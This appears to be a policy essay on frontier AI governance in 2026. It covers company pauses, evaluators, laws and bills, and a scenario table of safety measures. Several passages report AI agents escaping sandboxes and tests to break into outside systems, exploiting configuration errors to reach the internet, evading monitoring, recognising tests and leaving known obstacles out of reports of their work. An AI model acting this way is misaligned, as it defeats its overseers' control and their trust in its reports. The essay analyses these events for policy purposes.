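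Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, try to reconcile the camps by starting from two things both need: people have to keep meaningful influence in a world with advanced AI, and countries have to remain stable enough to build such a world. The camps still disagree about how much development people should give up for these aims.

### Six measures in four worlds

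The table below is the author's own analysis. In it, control is "easy" if improved versions of today's methods would keep superhuman AI in check, and "hard" if those methods would fail in ways people might not notice. Progress is "slow" if clear warnings come years before dangerous systems, and "fast" if they come only months or weeks before.

| Measure | Control easy, progress slow | Control easy, progress fast | Control hard, progress slow | Control hard, progress fast |
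|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Useful: they reveal ordinary accidents cheaply | Very useful: companies' best models may be unreleased | Very useful: governments have time to act | Limited: reports may arrive too late |
| Outside evaluators | Useful: they catch mistakes companies miss | Useful if they work inside the company | Useful, though models may recognise tests | Weak: they may approve what nobody can judge |
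| Security standards | Useful: they prevent theft and break-ins | Very useful: a stolen model is a large advantage | Very useful: they also make escape harder | Limited: a stronger system may find a way out |
| Defences against misuse | Useful: criminals will use AI anyway | Very useful: attacks may improve quickly | Useful: they also limit what an escaped system can do | Limited: attacks may outpace the defences |
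| Tested means to halt training | A small cost, perhaps for nothing | Useful: they buy time to fix faults and adapt | Very useful: they make later limits practical | Vital, but only if people use them early |
| Moratorium | Harmful: it delays benefits for little safety | Mostly harmful, though a short one could help people adapt | Valuable if rivals comply and research makes progress | Most valuable, but only if it starts in time |

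Each of the first five measures is probably worth adopting in all four worlds, but most of them offer the least protection in the last one, where people need it most. A moratorium isn't robust, because it does the most good where control is hard and the most harm where control is easy. Someone who thinks the last world is likely could still reasonably choose a moratorium, because a policy that does acceptably well in most futures may fail in the one that occurs.

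Some verdicts would change if we added a third question, whether rivals and governments could be trusted. If rivals wouldn't comply, a moratorium would lose much of its value even if AI is hard to control, and security standards would matter more because a rival that had fallen behind could steal the technology it lacked. If governments couldn't be trusted, the means to halt training would become more dangerous, because a president could use it to stop a company for political reasons or could exempt a favoured one. An exempted company could quickly build a large lead if AI research was already much faster than it is today.

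Lawmakers can reduce this danger by requiring that a halt cover every large developer, including government projects, and expire unless a second body renews it. Courts could review the evidence afterwards. These safeguards take time, which is a serious drawback when progress is fast. Lawmakers could compromise by letting officials order a stop of a few days immediately and requiring wider approval for anything longer.

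Easy measures may take the place of harder ones. A government that has introduced reporting duties can claim to have dealt with the danger, and companies may support these duties because they hope to avoid stricter rules. To prevent this, the law that creates the duties could state which findings would trigger a halt, who would have to order it and how soon.

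## What have companies and governments done so far?

Before any law required it, some AI companies promised to hold back in dangerous circumstances. In 2026 several of those circumstances arose, and the companies had to decide whether to keep their promises. Governments mostly acted after incidents, although a few laws now require precautions.

### Promises tied to danger

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) links the company's safeguards to what its models can do. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create entirely new ones. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

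The company reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the change. This makes sense if one company's caution achieves little while another creates the same danger. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. The pledge had required little of the company while the danger was remote, and Anthropic could later withdraw it because nobody outside had the power to enforce it.

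### The pauses

In August OpenAI followed its own policy even though doing so delayed its training. It had just learned that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in, and on 7 August it determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

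OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. Its new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The new precautions didn't prevent another escape. After the summer's attack, OpenAI removed many of its research systems' connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. In September, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. When the company set AI agents to attack its defences, they found weaknesses in almost all the services it had kept connected, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security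 risks*.

OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, cut off internet access during frontier training and resumed that training on 1 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the restart three weeks later. It said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

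Outsiders had not confirmed that the systems were safe. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

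Anthropic, too, paused some of its riskier work that summer. Its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Models released and a model withheld

The UK AI Security Institute often tests models before release, but a company can release a model before the institute has finished. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on the company's assurance that they worked.

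OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, even though it had already confirmed that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. The broadly released version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI also tested the model without its usual safeguards on a reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra never exceeded its permissions, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time.

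On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, the UK institute published a less favourable result. Astra broke safety rules in its tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. Both findings can be right, because a model may behave well in a situation modelled on a known incident and badly in others. A company that bases a release mainly on tests modelled on known incidents can miss failures in other situations.

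OpenAI then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model didn't stay within its permissions well enough or report its work to users accurately enough. This is the clearest case of a company holding back a finished model because of its own tests. No law required OpenAI to cancel the release, and the model had not caused any publicly known incident.

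Less than two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it has released with High capability for improving AI. According to its safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting its work.

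On most other alignment tests it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz takes similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The comparisons don't include GPT-6.1, so they don't show whether OpenAI had fixed the faults that led it to withhold that model. OpenAI's openness about the results is still useful, because outsiders can criticise the decision only if they know about them.

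### Outsiders inside the companies

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down and promised to bring outside evaluators into his company. He wrote that within a year a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him about the pace and pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

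Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to assess it from the inside. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone doing such assessments should have no other significant business with the company. In October, Anthropic also admitted six METR researchers. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

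METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR can tell readers when it disagrees with a removal. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom banking regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Regulators can also punish a bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. Even so, Anthropic has largely kept this promise.

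OpenAI has kept its pledge only in part. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can use some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data. But the projects are short and cover narrow subjects. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can talk only to some staff, and have not been asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

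| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; it needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
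| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms of OpenAI's new agreement with Apollo are still better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Under the new agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any cuts weaken its conclusions.

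OpenAI's treatment of its staff may discourage employees from speaking to outside evaluators. In October it fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes that. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says he asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer.

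Full access wouldn't solve every problem. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn from test results how a model will behave in situations that weren't tested. But evaluators inside a company can see how it responds to bad results, which outsiders testing a finished model can't.

### What governments can already enforce

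The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power over frontier models than any American law does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own American laboratory.

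California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest companies. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

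California sued OpenAI on 16 November under much older kinds of law. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading consumers about safety and creating a public nuisance. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He calls the Hugging Face hack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found in its models.

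California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the first by a state over the AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state sued four months after the break-in and is asking a judge to decide what counts as safe testing. Its nuisance claim rests partly on the risk OpenAI created, not only on damage already done, so a victory could let states act earlier next time. California has a financial reason to go easy on the industry. It attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

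The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. Developers let its intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

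### Bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" controlled by its developer. On 16 September he tried to advance the bill without a normal vote, a procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, objecting that the requirement was too open-ended and might extend to medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

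Such a switch would have helped little in July, because OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Kennedy's bill would also cover only models on sale, so it would not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Because the ban would be permanent, developers could not offer evidence to have it lifted, as they could under the prohibition proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence.

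Three other bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

* **The FRONTIER Act** would require outside audits and incident reports but set no binding federal safety standards.
* **The MONITOR Act** would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
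* **The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside companies and have them test models even before internal use.

Only the SAFE AI Act addresses the pace of development directly. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources a developer uses. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people.

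Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. The length of tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold in those 18 months if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, the reported rate. A regulator designed around the models of late 2026 would therefore begin by overseeing very different ones.

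| Measure | Before anyone shows harm | After harm | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own policies | Tests and safeguards | Pauses, if the company chooses | The company |
| White House Accord | Monitoring and an outside auditor | Nothing binding | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and safeguards | Incident reports | European Commission |
| California's frontier law | A published safety plan | Incident reports | Attorney general |
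| California's consumer and nuisance law | Honest claims about safety | Court orders and loss of profits | Attorney general and courts |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Risk plans and outside audits | Incident reports | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests, standards and limits on pace | Liability for unintended actions | Commerce Department and courts |

None of the bills had become law by early December, and any that fail to pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Their prospects may improve then, because Democrats won both houses in November. They hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They lack the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, so a strong bill would require his consent or substantial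 Republican support.

### Reasons for not slowing down

Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and argued that whoever wins in AI wins overall. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. Shakeel Hashim replies in The Guardian that each company gains by racing even though all would be better off if they slowed down, and that governments exist to set a minimum standard for everyone. An American standard would solve this problem among American companies, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones.

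A longer slowdown uses up more of the American lead over China. If that lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a two-week pause would use up less than a tenth of it. The lead also depends on chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then, and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Stricter export rules could preserve some of the lead that a pause would use up.

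An agreement with China would be a more direct answer. The two governments have begun a dialogue on advanced AI, but talks alone don't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's laboratories.

Others suspect the companies' motives. National Review's editors argued that Amodei and Altman lead the industry and would benefit if the government entrenched them as "virtual utilities". Yann LeCun considers capture and centralised control the biggest danger, because AI will increasingly determine what information people see. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews. That support could come from concern about safety, self-interest or both.

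The design of a rule affects how much it favours incumbents. The FRONTIER Act varies its duties with the size of the developer and focuses on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A small competitor would therefore have fewer duties to meet. A licence like the one in the MONITOR Act carries a greater risk of regulatory capture, because an official could protect established companies by refusing licences to newcomers.

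Vice President JD Vance answered the developers, "If you’re building Frankenstein, stop." OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled release are evidence that companies can stop voluntarily. But OpenAI began its main pauses only after its agents had escaped, relied on its own evidence to end the September pause, and gave outsiders less access than Altman had promised. Reuters also notes that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

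Vance's advice is hardest to follow when a company expects its rivals to continue, so Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down together. The White House's SI Force, set up to deal with superintelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Because the Accord is voluntary, a company can miss the deadline without breaking any law.
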